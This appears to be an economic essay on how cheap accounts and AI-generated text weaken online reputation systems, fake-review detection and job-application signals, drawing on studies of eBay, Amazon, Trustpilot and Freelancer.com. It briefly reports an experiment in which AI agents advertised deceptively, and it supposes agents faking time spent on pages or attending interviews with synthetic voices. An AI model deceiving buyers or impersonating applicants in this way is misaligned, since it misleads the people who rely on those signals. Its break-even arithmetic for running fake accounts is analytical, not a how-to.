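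The average removal rate of 50.4% was the highest in the series, up from 13% in 2024. But losing an account matters little when a replacement costs a few cents. The low price makes the account a cheap pseudonym, a name its owner can drop along with its bad record.

An X account for 1.3 euro cents costs less than the 10 US cents that the Cambridge index gives for verification alone. The most likely reason is that sellers register accounts wherever phone numbers are cheapest, while the index averages over all countries. If so, the average overstates the cost for anyone who doesn't care which country an account comes from. The two sources are not fully independent, because the company Trementum helped develop the index and also ran the NATO centre's experiment.

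### When a fake account pays for itself

The operator on the freelance site runs several dozen profiles. American phone numbers for forty profiles, at 29 cents each, cost about $12. Selling one generated cover as a drawing for $120 brings in ten times that. A phone check can't keep this operator out, and wouldn't even if the numbers cost ten times as much.

Margins are tighter for an operator who sells engagement. In 2022, about €10 bought 10,000 fake likes or 200 fake comments, or 0.1 cents a like and 5 cents a comment. At those prices, a Facebook account bought for 8.6 cents earns back its cost after 86 likes or two comments. Comments may have become cheaper since. In a test on adverts, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues received 17,442 comments for €121, or 0.7 cents each, partly because sellers delivered more than three times the number ordered on Instagram. At that price, the same account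 needs 13 comments to earn back its cost.

Somebody also has to run the account, and for a convincing one this used to be the main expense. Let p be the price of a verification, s the share that work, L the number of weeks an account lasts and u the weekly cost of upkeep. The account breaks even if each week it earns

u + p / (sL)

If platforms remove half of all accounts every five weeks, roughly the average in the NATO centre's test, an account lasts about seven weeks on average. The calculation here uses a success rate of 90% and two assumed figures for the weekly upkeep of each account: 50 cents for a worker who earns $3 an hour and spends ten minutes on it, and 2 cents for an AI agent that does the same job.

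| Country of the phone number | Cost of a usable account | Weekly break-even, run by a worker | Weekly break-even, run by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $0.11 | $0.52 | $0.04 |
| United States | $0.29 | $0.54 | $0.06 |
| Japan | $5.48 | $1.28 | $0.80 |

When a worker runs a fake account, upkeep costs far more than a British or American phone number, so the phone check hardly matters. When an AI agent runs it, an account that brings in 10 cents a week becomes worth running, and a lot of petty fakery becomes profitable for the first time. The phone number also becomes most of the remaining cost. Switching from a British number to a Japanese one multiplies the income needed to break even by about 2.5 with a worker and about 22 with an agent. Cheap upkeep therefore makes a phone check more useful than before if it requires an expensive number, but no more useful if a cheap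 number will pass.

Labour also used to limit how many fake accounts someone could run. According to the University of Cambridge, a network of 1,140 accounts on X used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Running those accounts by hand for ten minutes a week each would take 190 hours, the work of about five full-time employees.

AI might also help accounts survive longer, which would lower the break-even further. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report an analysis by Cyabra, a firm that detects fake accounts, in which newer accounts use AI-written text to blend into real conversations instead of spamming. Their own test was inconclusive. Fake engagement arrived faster on AI-generated posts than on manually created ones on X and Instagram, but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte.

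### What SIM rules do to the price

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. That is plausible, but the countries they compare also differ in other ways, including how many operators want their numbers. Min reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* that the researchers believe photo identification rules elsewhere would raise the cost of fakes.

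A phone number price like Japan's, about €4.25, would stop some fakes but not others. At the 2022 rates, an account would have to deliver 4,250 likes to earn that back, and few would last that long. The freelance operator's forty profiles would cost $219 instead of $12, but two covers at $120 each would still pay for them. Requiring photo identification also burdens every honest SIM buyer, and some of them have no suitable document. The same comparison of price and earnings applies to stronger credentials if their holders can sell them.

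Operators can also get around national rules by buying numbers from other countries. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors stopped selling verifications on Russian numbers in September 2025, but they kept selling verifications on foreign numbers, in some cases from within Russia. A local rule should work best on messaging apps, where users can see the number's country. The Cambridge researchers suggest that other platforms label each account's country of origin, though they concede that many vendors already sell ways around such labels.

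Britain has made it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm, which Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, describes as a device that can use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn. The ban is part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, a year later than the date in the university's account. People who have a good reason or have made proper checks are exempt, according to the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business*, and the maximum penalty in England and Wales is an unlimited fine. In July the Home Office published guidance for police and the public, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), and the ban was in force by 3 November.

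Ministers wanted the ban mainly to stop scam texts, although the Home Office admitted during its consultation that it had no exact data on how many of those come from SIM farms. The ban also targets fake accounts, which SIM farms let criminals create in huge numbers, according to a National Crime Agency official quoted in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026). The operation announced alongside the ban led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. Those figures concern phishing, so the price of a British verification would better measure the ban's effect on fake accounts.

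The Cambridge team says that researchers can use its index to track the effects of the law. As of April 2026, the index's change log listed nothing after the first version of July 2024. The 10-cent average ends in July 2025, 15 months before the ban took effect, so any test would have to use the daily prices from just before and after the ban and compare Britain with countries that did not change their laws. If British verifications rose in price while American ones did not, the ban would be the likely cause. Even if the ban made a Facebook account registered on a British number more expensive, one registered on an American number could still post to British users.

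## Can reputation survive cheap accounts and machine-written reviews?

A new account costs a few cents, but one with four hundred satisfied customers can earn its owner a living. Most online markets rely on that difference to discourage cheating. Their reputation systems, meaning the ratings, reviews and sales histories that let strangers judge a trading partner, work as long as the seller has more to lose by cheating than to gain, though they don't show whether the seller is human. AI agents weaken these systems because an operator can cheaply replace an account that has lost its good reputation and use software to write favorable reviews for the new one.

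### A good name as a bond

In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) models a market where buyers can't see quality before they pay, so a seller can cut corners and keep the savings until buyers catch on. Sellers resist doing so only if good products keep selling for more than they cost to supply and cheating would end that income. The premium acts as a bond that the seller forfeits by cheating.

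The inspector who visits flats for tenants abroad spends $70 on a genuine report and could fake one for $5. Suppose the inspector sells one report a week and discounts income by 2% for every week of delay, mainly because the inspector may leave the trade anyway. If tenants expose a fake before the next sale, cheating saves $65 once and costs the inspector all later profit. Honesty is then more profitable at any price above $71.30, which is the $70 cost plus 2% of the $65 saving.

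Tenants discover a fake only when they move in, though, and by then the inspector may have sold several more. If n reports go out before the bad reviews arrive, the lowest price that keeps the inspector honest is

70 + 65 × (1.02ⁿ − 1)

The $65 is where AI comes in. If a convincing fake used to take $40 of somebody's time, cheating saved only $30.

| Reports sold before tenants find out | Lowest honest price if cheating saves $30 | Lowest honest price if cheating saves $65 |
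|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70.60 | $71.30 |
| 5 | $73.12 | $76.77 |
| 10 | $76.57 | $84.23 |
| 20 | $84.58 | $101.59 |

Tenants will pay at most $100, so in the bottom right-hand corner no price they would accept is high enough to keep the inspector honest. Halving the delay before bad news comes out, from ten reports to five, almost exactly offsets the lower cost of fakes. A platform that can't make faking more expensive can therefore shorten this delay instead.

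The premium also repays the cost of building a reputation. A new inspector has no bond to lose, so if tenants paid a new name $84, an operator could sell ten fakes, drop the name and start again. Cautious tenants will therefore pay a newcomer no more than $5, the cost of making a fake, and at that price an operator selling fakes earns nothing. An honest newcomer who sells ten genuine reports at $5 loses $65 on each, and the later premium of $14.23 a report is just enough to recover that loss over time.

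### Paying dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that this harshness towards newcomers is hard to avoid when names are free. In their model, people in a large population meet random partners, and anyone can take a new name at any time. A cheat can come back as a newcomer, so the only way to punish cheats is to treat newcomers badly. Plenty of cooperation survives, but newcomers must at first accept poor treatment from people with established names.

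A community could not keep trusting every newcomer until one of them abused the trust, because the model includes occasional mistakes and even one would end that arrangement. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable convention can sustain much more cooperation than dues do. Honest newcomers therefore face dues that exist because of cheats. An illustrator who has drawn for twenty years and joins the freelance site today looks the same as the operator's forty-first profile.

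Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for names. People can trust a newcomer who has paid a large enough entry fee, but the fee shuts out anyone who expects to earn little. It would have to be at least $650 to deter an operator who can sell ten fake flat reports before anyone notices. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to provide the alternative, a free name that its holder cannot replace.

Dues also have to require something that software can't do. Selling genuine reports cheaply qualifies, because somebody has to visit the flats. But many sites instead ask newcomers for time or activity, such as a three-month probation or fifty useful answers on a forum. An operator can put forty accounts through probation at the same time and have an agent write the two thousand answers they need. Such dues now burden genuine newcomers more than operators of fake accounts.

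### What a good name was worth on eBay

Comparing the prices that old and new sellers get doesn't isolate the value of a reputation, because experienced sellers also write better listings, answer questions faster and may have better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who traded in vintage postcards, had an eBay score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts, made up 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his old account. The two lots in a pair appeared two weeks apart, with the same terms and service.

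Under the established name, 63% of lots sold, compared with 56% under the new names. When unsold lots are taken into account, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when the seller used the established name, or about a dollar on a lot with the average starting price of $13. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 18%.

These dues are far lower than the theory requires. A seller with no postcards could have opened an account, collected about $12 a lot instead of $13, and vanished. Something other than reputation must have held fraud down. eBay asked for a verifiable email address or a credit card and investigated complaints, which probably helped. Ordinary honesty surely helped too, when anyone who wanted forty accounts had to run them by hand.

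Next, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative comments on each, complaining that the goods weren't as described. Across 35 more pairs of lots, buyers offered these accounts no less than they offered accounts without complaints. Yet complaints did help predict trouble. In eBay's records for one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints had trouble in 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.50% for sellers with one earlier complaint. At the time, the listing page showed only a net score, so a buyer had to click to find the complaint. With only 35 pairs, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

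Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Over ten weeks, the first rate would raise sales by 63% and the second would cut them by 57%. Later negatives arrived 25% faster and did less damage. Some of the fall may have come from sellers who had stopped trying rather than from buyers who had read the comment. Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave, and they collected more negatives than usual just before they left, as one would expect if they were exploiting what remained of their reputation. In a 2004 draft, Cabral and Hortacsu suggested that some of these sellers may have come back under new names.

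### Graded baseball cards

Baseball cards allow a direct comparison between reputation and a paid check. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, tracked eBay auctions of five popular cards, worth $30 to $120 each, for seven months in 2001. A card's value depends heavily on the state of its corners, edges and surface, which a blurry scan doesn't show. Buyers paid 33% to 51% more when the seller claimed the card was in excellent condition.

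Jin and Kato then bought cards from both boastful and modest sellers and sent them to professional graders. The boastful sellers were more likely to send a counterfeit or nothing at all, and the genuine cards they sent were no better than anyone else's. Some buyers were evidently paying a large premium for sellers' boasts, which AI models write very well.

Ratings gave buyers partial protection. Highly rated sellers boasted and cheated less, but their genuine cards were no better than other sellers'. Sellers with poor ratings could win back bidders by making a bold claim. Jin and Kato blame two loopholes. First, eBay counted every kind of deal equally, so a person could earn points by buying trinkets and then use those points to sell expensive cards. Second, changing names cost almost nothing. They came across two sellers who had built up good ratings, cheated a series of buyers, drawn more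 than 20 complaints and abandoned their accounts.

Certification was more reliable. For $6 to $20, a grading firm would score a card out of 10, seal it in a plastic case that shows any tampering, and give it a serial number anyone could look up. In July 2001, the standard price guide's low price for a Ken Griffey Jr. rookie card was $60 at grade 8, $150 at grade 9 and $1,200 at grade 10. Those differences mostly reflect the cards' condition, not an authenticity premium. But grading must have raised the price of the best cards by more than the fee, or their owners would not have paid for it.

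The grading fee is the same whatever the grade, so grading makes sense mainly for good cards. In Jin and Kato's model, this splits the market. The best cards are sold online with a grade, middling cards are sold in shops where buyers can use a magnifying glass, and the worst, Akerlof's lemons, are sold online without a grade.

Card grading has one advantage over human verification, which is that the grader seals the certificate to the card, while a verified person can still hand their account to an AI agent.

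### What a five-star review costs

Sellers can also buy the reputation itself. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. They recorded about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. Although the practice is unlawful, they found about 23 groups on an average day, each with some 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews.

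A seller would ask a group member to find the product by searching Amazon, buy it, wait about ten days and post a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a cash commission, averaging $6.24. The reviewers were Americans with a history of reviews, and because they had bought the product, their reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge.

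Most of the cost of buying a review is the product itself. If an item sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a seller who gives it away also loses Amazon's 8% commission, the sales tax and the PayPal fee, for a total of $19.37. Each extra genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost after 2.4 sales. If the item costs $20 to make, perhaps because it is better, the review costs $24.37 and each sale earns $3, so the seller needs 8.1 sales. Buying reviews is therefore most profitable for cheaply made goods.

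A fake comment on social media costs a few cents. The badge makes a fake review hundreds of times more expensive, but sellers bought fake reviews anyway. Writing the text was never the expensive part, so a model that does it for free saves the seller little, at most part of a commission that most sellers didn't pay.

The campaigns worked for a while. Products received about twice as many reviews a week, and their weekly average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5 before sinking back within two to four weeks. Average sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Since sellers often cut prices and advertised more at the same time, He and colleagues isolated the effect of the reviews by studying March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. They compared 74 products whose sellers had recruited reviewers around that time with products whose sellers had recruited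 at other times. Amazon ranks its best seller number one, so a higher rank number means lower sales. The rank number rose by about 22% for the 74 products and fell by about 16% for the others.

The evidence mostly counts against the theory that fake reviews help honest newcomers by letting a good product with no reviews buy its first few and earn the rest. After sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell and average ratings ended up lower than before the buying began. Products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when they started buying reviews fared worst. Two months after the campaign, more than 20% of their new ratings were one-star. Some of those ratings may come from customers who wanted to correct an inflated score, but those customers had also been misled.

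Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but the average delay was more than 100 days and the average campaign lasted only 23. Amazon also left the products' higher search rankings largely intact. It could lower those rankings as a further penalty, He and colleagues suggest.

A later study by the same team, described in an interview with Nautilus, found a quicker way to detect products with fake reviews. Their sellers have to recruit from a fairly small pool of willing reviewers, so the same reviewers keep appearing under the same products, forming clusters that can be used to identify those products with high accuracy. An operator with thousands of aged accounts could avoid forming clusters by using each account once, but every account would still have to buy the product.

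### Did new AI models change Trustpilot's reviews?

Many review sites don't require a purchase. On Trustpilot, where people rate companies, 40% of the reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 were unverified, meaning Trustpilot had not linked them to a confirmed transaction. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) used this to look for signs of machine-written reviews without identifying individual ones, which both people and software do badly.

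The researchers listed ten dates in those two years on which OpenAI released a model, cut its prices or did both. If people use the models to write fake reviews, unverified reviews should change just after those dates, while verified ones, which are harder to fake, should not. From 13.8 million reviews, the researchers kept those posted in the seven days before or after each date, leaving out the day itself. That left 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies. For each company, they measured how much more the unverified reviews changed than the verified ones between the week before and the week after.

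Verified ratings hardly moved. Unverified ratings fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The gap between verified and unverified reviews had been steady in the days before each event, as the method requires.

This is a very small effect. Unverified reviews were already about one star lower than verified ones, a gap 60 times as large. About 560,000 unverified reviews were posted in the ten weeks after the events, and 0.34% of them is about 1,900, or 27 a day across the whole site. The estimate is rough because the regression weights a company's busy and quiet days equally. Still, 27 reviews a day among 72,000 companies seems unlikely to threaten the site, though Lerman and colleagues consider the shift economically meaningful at Trustpilot's scale.

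This result is also less certain than the millions of reviews suggest. The researchers allow for random differences between companies, but every company went through the same ten dates. Anything else that affected unverified reviews across the site in a few of those weeks could produce a gap of this size. One of the ten events was the release of a small model for live voice conversation, an unlikely tool for writing reviews.

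The effect came from new models rather than price cuts, as one would expect given how little a review cost to generate. The average review is 33 words long, and at OpenAI's March 2023 price a dollar would have paid for about 10,000 of them, so a discount would have saved an operator almost nothing. The one price cut that clearly moved ratings came on 1 March 2023, the same day OpenAI first let developers build ChatGPT's model into their own software.

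#### Sabotage, complaints or filtering

Lerman and colleagues think that businesses are using AI mainly to attack rivals. If Trustpilot notices fake praise, the company being praised is the obvious suspect, while a fake complaint about a competitor could have come from anyone. Bad reviews also influence customers more than good ones, and a detailed, believable complaint is harder to write than a line of praise, so a better model helps more with complaints. This interpretation fits the evidence from Amazon, where attacking a rival means buying its product, whereas an unverified complaint on Trustpilot requires no purchase.

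But nobody knows who wrote the reviews or why. A better chatbot might also make it easier for customers with real grievances to complain, and their reviews would be honest even if partly machine-written. The timing also fits sabotage poorly, because the effect was strongest three to five days after an event and then faded, whereas a better model makes sabotage easier for good. A short burst looks more like people trying out a new tool, or like a campaign that ended or that Trustpilot shut down.

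The effect was concentrated among companies with the fewest reviews (50 to 80 over the two years) and those with the most (more than 431). Lerman and colleagues suggest that a few bad reviews can badly hurt a small company, and that luring away even a small share of a large company's customers is profitable. Both explanations are plausible, but so is the guess that mid-sized companies make the best targets. The length and similarity of reviews did not change measurably, although the researchers had expected machine-written text to be more uniform. A few extra reviews in a thousand would be too few to produce a detectable change in either.

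The most serious problem is that the study includes only the reviews that Trustpilot left up. Trustpilot says it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, most of them automatically. Suppose it receives 1,000 unverified reviews, removes 60 and publishes 940. Judging by the study's averages, roughly 40% of the published reviews give one star and 51% give five. If Trustpilot removes nine more five-star reviews in the week after a release, the share of one-star reviews rises by 0.4 points, the share of five-star reviews falls by 0.5 points and the average rating falls by 0.017 stars. Nine extra deletions per thousand reviews would therefore reproduce almost the entire result, even if nobody wrote an additional complaint.

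Such a change could be a response to AI. If companies used each new AI model to write reviews praising themselves, and Trustpilot's filter responded by deleting five-star reviews more aggressively, the published reviews would turn more negative even though the fakes were positive. Lerman and colleagues accept that they can't rule out filtering. They find a simple site-wide change unlikely, since platforms react more slowly than fraudsters and the effect appears in bursts at particular companies. But a filter that detects bursts would also act at particular companies. They call their estimate a lower bound on AI activity, but that is true only if the extra one-star reviews are fake.

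### What a verified-purchase badge proves

A verified-purchase badge proves that a payment took place, which makes sabotage expensive. Posting a fake one-star review of a rival's $25 product costs the attacker nearly $27 with tax, and the rival's other competitors share the benefit. For this reason, according to He and colleagues, fake negative reviews are unlikely on Amazon.

The verified-buyer badge does much less against bought praise. On the products in the Facebook groups, 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted had the badge, compared with 96% of those it left up. The deleted reviews were also longer and had nearly twice as many photographs, so the usual signs of effort were misleading as well.

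The protection also depends on the product costing something to make. At the rates He and colleagues use, a seller who refunds the buyer of a $5 download loses only the tax and fees, about 87 cents. An e-book author can therefore buy positive reviews for far less than a humidifier maker, and competes with operators who generate books as easily as reviews.

Verified reviews can mislead even when they are genuine. On Trustpilot, they averaged about a star more than unverified ones before any of the events. Angry customers may prefer to stay anonymous, and Lerman and colleagues also point out that businesses may encourage satisfied customers in particular to leave verified reviews. A site that hid all unverified reviews would remove some fakes, but also complaints from real customers whom the company never invited to leave a review.

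The badge also doesn't show who wrote the review. A customer can buy a kettle, dislike it and have an agent write the complaint. Most readers want to know about the kettle, so they probably wouldn't mind unless the agent had invented the details. A payment record can't show whether it did.

### Staking money on a claim

A bad reputation reduces a seller's future income, which matters little to an operator who plans to disappear. A platform could instead require sellers to stake money up front on their claims and lose it if a claim turns out to be false. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested this in an experimental marketplace with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. AI agents advertised deceptively, but did so less when the design included staked claims.

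In the flat market, faking a report saves an inspector $65. If inspectors lose their stake on half of all fakes, a stake of $130 removes the gain. The stake works from the first sale, even under a new name, so tenants have no reason to treat newcomers worse than established inspectors. If an honest inspector wrongly loses the stake on one report in fifty, the average cost is $2.60 a report, well within the $30 margin. Finding the cash is harder, because an inspector with ten reports outstanding has $1,300 locked up until the tenants move in. Like an entry fee, this keeps out people without savings, although honest inspectors get most of their money back.

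Someone also has to decide which claims were false. In an experiment, the organisers can set each product's quality, so they know which claims are false. A platform has to weigh a tenant's complaint against the inspector's report. If the tenant receives the stake, tenants have a reason to complain falsely, and an agent can write false complaints as easily as false reports.

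## What happened to job applications when AI could write them?

Job applicants also used to put something at stake, though it was time rather than money, so a tailored application could meet Spence's condition for a useful signal. Within months, AI cut the time needed for tailoring to almost nothing. Because the change was so fast and happened on websites that log every application, hiring is the clearest test of what happens when a signal no longer takes effort to send.

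The best records come from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers, many of them in India and Pakistan, apply with a price (the bid) and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the site's internal data on about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they drew. The data cover nearly everything an employer could see. They also include how long a worker spent on an application and whether the site's own AI tool had written it, which employers couldn't see.

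### What two minutes of effort were worth

Galdin and Silbert used an AI model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to mark each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions, which count double, cover tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details, avoided boilerplate and understood the goal of the task. The other four cover general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker gets no marks for tailoring. Scores run from 0 to 18, and the average before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 was 5.2. On a small sample, the model's marks differed from a person's no more than two people's marks did from each other.

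Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation (roughly three points) higher on tailoring to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in the bid, which averaged $149. General writing quality on its own had no detectable effect, so employers were paying for the tailoring.

Tailoring was worth paying for because it reflected effort. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half between opening a job and applying. But a given worker wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent longer, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A worker who spends two minutes reading about a broken shopping cart has probably worked out whether they can fix it.

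In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Proposals written with it had an average score of 11.9, close to the range where employers had once been most likely to hire. Those that took longer scored lower.

By the spring and summer of 2024, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in how well an application was tailored to the job at $14.85, down from $25.67. Tailoring scores varied more by then, so the value of each extra point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3. Employers were right to care less about tailoring, because a high score no longer made a five-star job more likely. More time spent on the application still did, by almost as much as before. Freelancer.com logs clicks, so it could show employers how long each worker spent, but AI agents would then fake that time by leaving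 the page open.

| Measure | Kind of result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | Observed | 29 | 63 |
| Bid cut that helps as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | Estimated from actual hiring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Bid cut that helps as much as one standard deviation more reputation | Estimated from actual hiring | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Average winning bid | Observed | $113.24 | $107.98 |
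| Average winning bid | Simulated loss of the signal | $108.02 | $102.68 |
| Share of jobs filled | Simulated loss of the signal | 40.9% | 40.2% |

### Removing the signal in a simulation

The observed changes have several possible causes. Applications per job more than doubled, and AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how well workers did them. To isolate the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability a and a cost c of doing the job, both hidden from the employer, and chooses a bid b and an effort e to make this as large as possible:

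(b − c) × P(b, e) − C(e, a)

P is the chance of getting the job, and C is the cost of effort, which is lower for more able workers. The employer sees a score for each worker that reflects effort imperfectly, guesses their ability from it, and hires whoever offers the best value for money, or nobody.

The researchers know how often each combination of bid and effort won the job, so they can infer workers' ability from the bids and effort they chose. Suppose a worker would clear $90 on a job, and one more minute on the proposal would raise the chance of getting it by one percentage point. That minute is worth 90 cents in expected earnings. A worker who stops there must need more than 90 cents to make another minute worthwhile, while one who continues must need less, and the model treats the second worker as abler. "Ability" therefore means anything that makes a worker willing to put effort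 into a proposal for less money, which could be skill but also keenness or a quiet week. The link between effort and five-star jobs supports the skill interpretation but doesn't prove it.

By this measure, employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability at $97 more than one at the 20th. Reputation, country and response speed together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers tended to need slightly higher pay.

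Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with uninformative proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers with high costs lost the most, 24%, because they could no longer justify their price. Winning bids fell by 5%. Workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market, even counting the time they saved on writing. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower pay more than made up for weaker work. Together, workers and employers lost about 1%.

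The simulation removes the signal entirely, whereas employers in 2024 still paid something for tailoring. It also keeps the number of applicants fixed and assumes that AI makes nobody better at the job itself. The observed fall in winning bids, also about 5%, could just as well come from the extra competition, so it doesn't confirm the simulation's result.

### Letters written by hand lost value too

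Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications to 114,000 web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site, over eight months of 2023 that spanned the button's launch. Only workers on plans costing at least $8.95 a month received it, so the researchers could compare changes in their applications with changes in everyone else's. They measured tailoring by how much a letter's distinctive words overlapped with those in the job description. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the button appeared, so the comparison depends on the assumption that GPT-4's effect had settled by then.

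Using the button raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and workers who used to send generic letters gained the most from having it. Access to it may also have raised the chance of a callback (the employer opening a private chat) by about 5%, but that result did not hold in the researchers' robustness checks.

Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Tailoring lost 70% of its effect on callbacks in letters written with the button and 36% in letters written without it. Workers who wrote their own letters were much like honest inspectors who get the pooled price for their reports. Their true loss is uncertain because some letters written without the button probably came from ChatGPT, which the site's records don't show. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring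 by 51%, compared with 29% for other employers.

Employers relied more on reputation instead. Its weight in callbacks rose by 22% but did not change in final offers. Galdin and Silbert's data show the same shift over a longer period, with the value of one standard deviation of reputation rising from $28 to $46. The switch makes sense because reputation predicts five-star jobs. But if Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation explains little of the difference in ability, employers have replaced an informative signal that became easy to fake with a harder-to-fake signal that is less informative.

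### Worse sorting, but not yet a collapse

Trade has hardly shrunk on Freelancer.com, unlike in Akerlof's market. After ChatGPT's release, employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and workers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate. Cui and colleagues found no change in interviews, hiring, completion or wages in the months after the button appeared.

Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, reports a similar pattern among more than 800 European organisations in its benchmark report, *The Hire Standard*. Applications rose by 385% between 2022 and 2025, but "jobs closed with a hire" rose by only 13%. The 13% probably refers to the share of vacancies filled, because the report also shows 57% fewer recruiters and 113% more hires per recruiter, which together imply about 8% fewer hires in total.

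Employers can tolerate applications that reveal less about applicants when they still have ratings and prices to go on and when a hiring mistake costs them a $113 job. The harm so far is that work goes less reliably to the people who would do it best.

Neither study can rule out a slower version of the exit Akerlof described, in which the better workers leave. Galdin and Silbert's model assumes that workers arrive at random and always apply, so nobody in it can leave. Cui and colleagues' data stop five months after the launch. In the longer data, the number of accounts that applied grew from 92,000 to 134,000, and the share that had never won a job on the site rose from 71% to 84%. Some able workers may have left unnoticed among so many arrivals.

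### More applications for fewer jobs

Figures on application volume outside freelancing come mostly from companies that sell remedies for high volume, but they are based on counts of actual applications. The average vacancy on Greenhouse drew 242 applications in one quarter of 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2017, according to *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025). By July 2026 the average was about 254, according to Royle (2026) in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform*, so growth on that platform has slowed. *About that Surge in Job Applications*, from Recruiting Headlines, reports data from Ashby, a Greenhouse competitor, that put the average above 300 and suggest that applicants are half as likely to get a first interview as five years earlier.

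Small businesses in the United States receive 474 applications per hire and the largest employers 171, according to Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026). Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, however, says most applicants chase the same famous companies (Royle, *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*, 2026).

AI isn't the only cause. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, which draws on 165 million applications, reports that hiring is still 30% below its 2021 level, so more people are competing for fewer jobs. But AI makes it sensible for each of them to apply everywhere. Chait mentions tools costing about $20 that apply to every vacancy they can find. If a tool sends 1,000 applications, each costs 2 cents. With 254 applicants for each job, an average application has about a 0.4% chance of success. Even if an automated application has a tenth of that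 chance, $50 spent on 2,500 of them should produce about one job on average.

The work of sorting applicants has shifted to employers. Gem reports that interviews per hire have risen by 33%, and that a technical hire now takes 26 hours of interviewers' time. If that time grew at the same rate, about six and a half of those hours are new.

### What employers and job sites have tried

More than half of employers have added an extra interview with a person, which slows hiring, according to *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), which reports a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. Nine in ten recruiters also admit to having turned away real candidates they took for AI, according to *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026). *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated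 applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports 89% for Britain and Ireland. Employers rarely learn who a rejected applicant was, so these figures are better evidence of how much employers doubt applicants than of how often they reject real ones by mistake. An identity check would clear some of the real people, but it wouldn't show whether they could do the job.

Greenhouse has bought a company that makes AI voice interviewers, so that every applicant can have an interview. Chait argues that nobody would send thousands of applications if each one required an interview. That holds only if applicants have to attend the interviews themselves. If an agent with a synthetic voice could take them instead, the burden would fall on honest applicants. Someone who needs 250 applications to find a job would spend about 83 hours on 20-minute interviews.

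AI interviews may also put off the candidates employers most want. People who already have jobs are avoiding companies that use them, according to *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026). If so, the interviews create a small lemons problem of their own, because applicants with other options leave first.

If employers let AI read the letters, an applicant's choice of software could decide who gets through. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven AI models wrote applications for ten jobs with fifty candidates each, and nine models, including some of the writers, judged them. The judges consistently preferred letters by certain models, whatever the candidate's qualifications, and tended to favour their own. Letters from models that run on the applicant's own computer did worse.

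Job sites have tried to make applications scarce again. Since June 2025, Greenhouse (2025) has let job seekers mark one application a month as their "Dream Job". Using the flag on one employer means not using it on another, a limit that AI can't remove. Chait says that employers hire these applicants at about five times the usual rate. The flag alone doesn't explain the difference, since people presumably save it for jobs that suit them, and five times the usual 0.4% is still only 2%. People can also get around the limit by opening more than one account.

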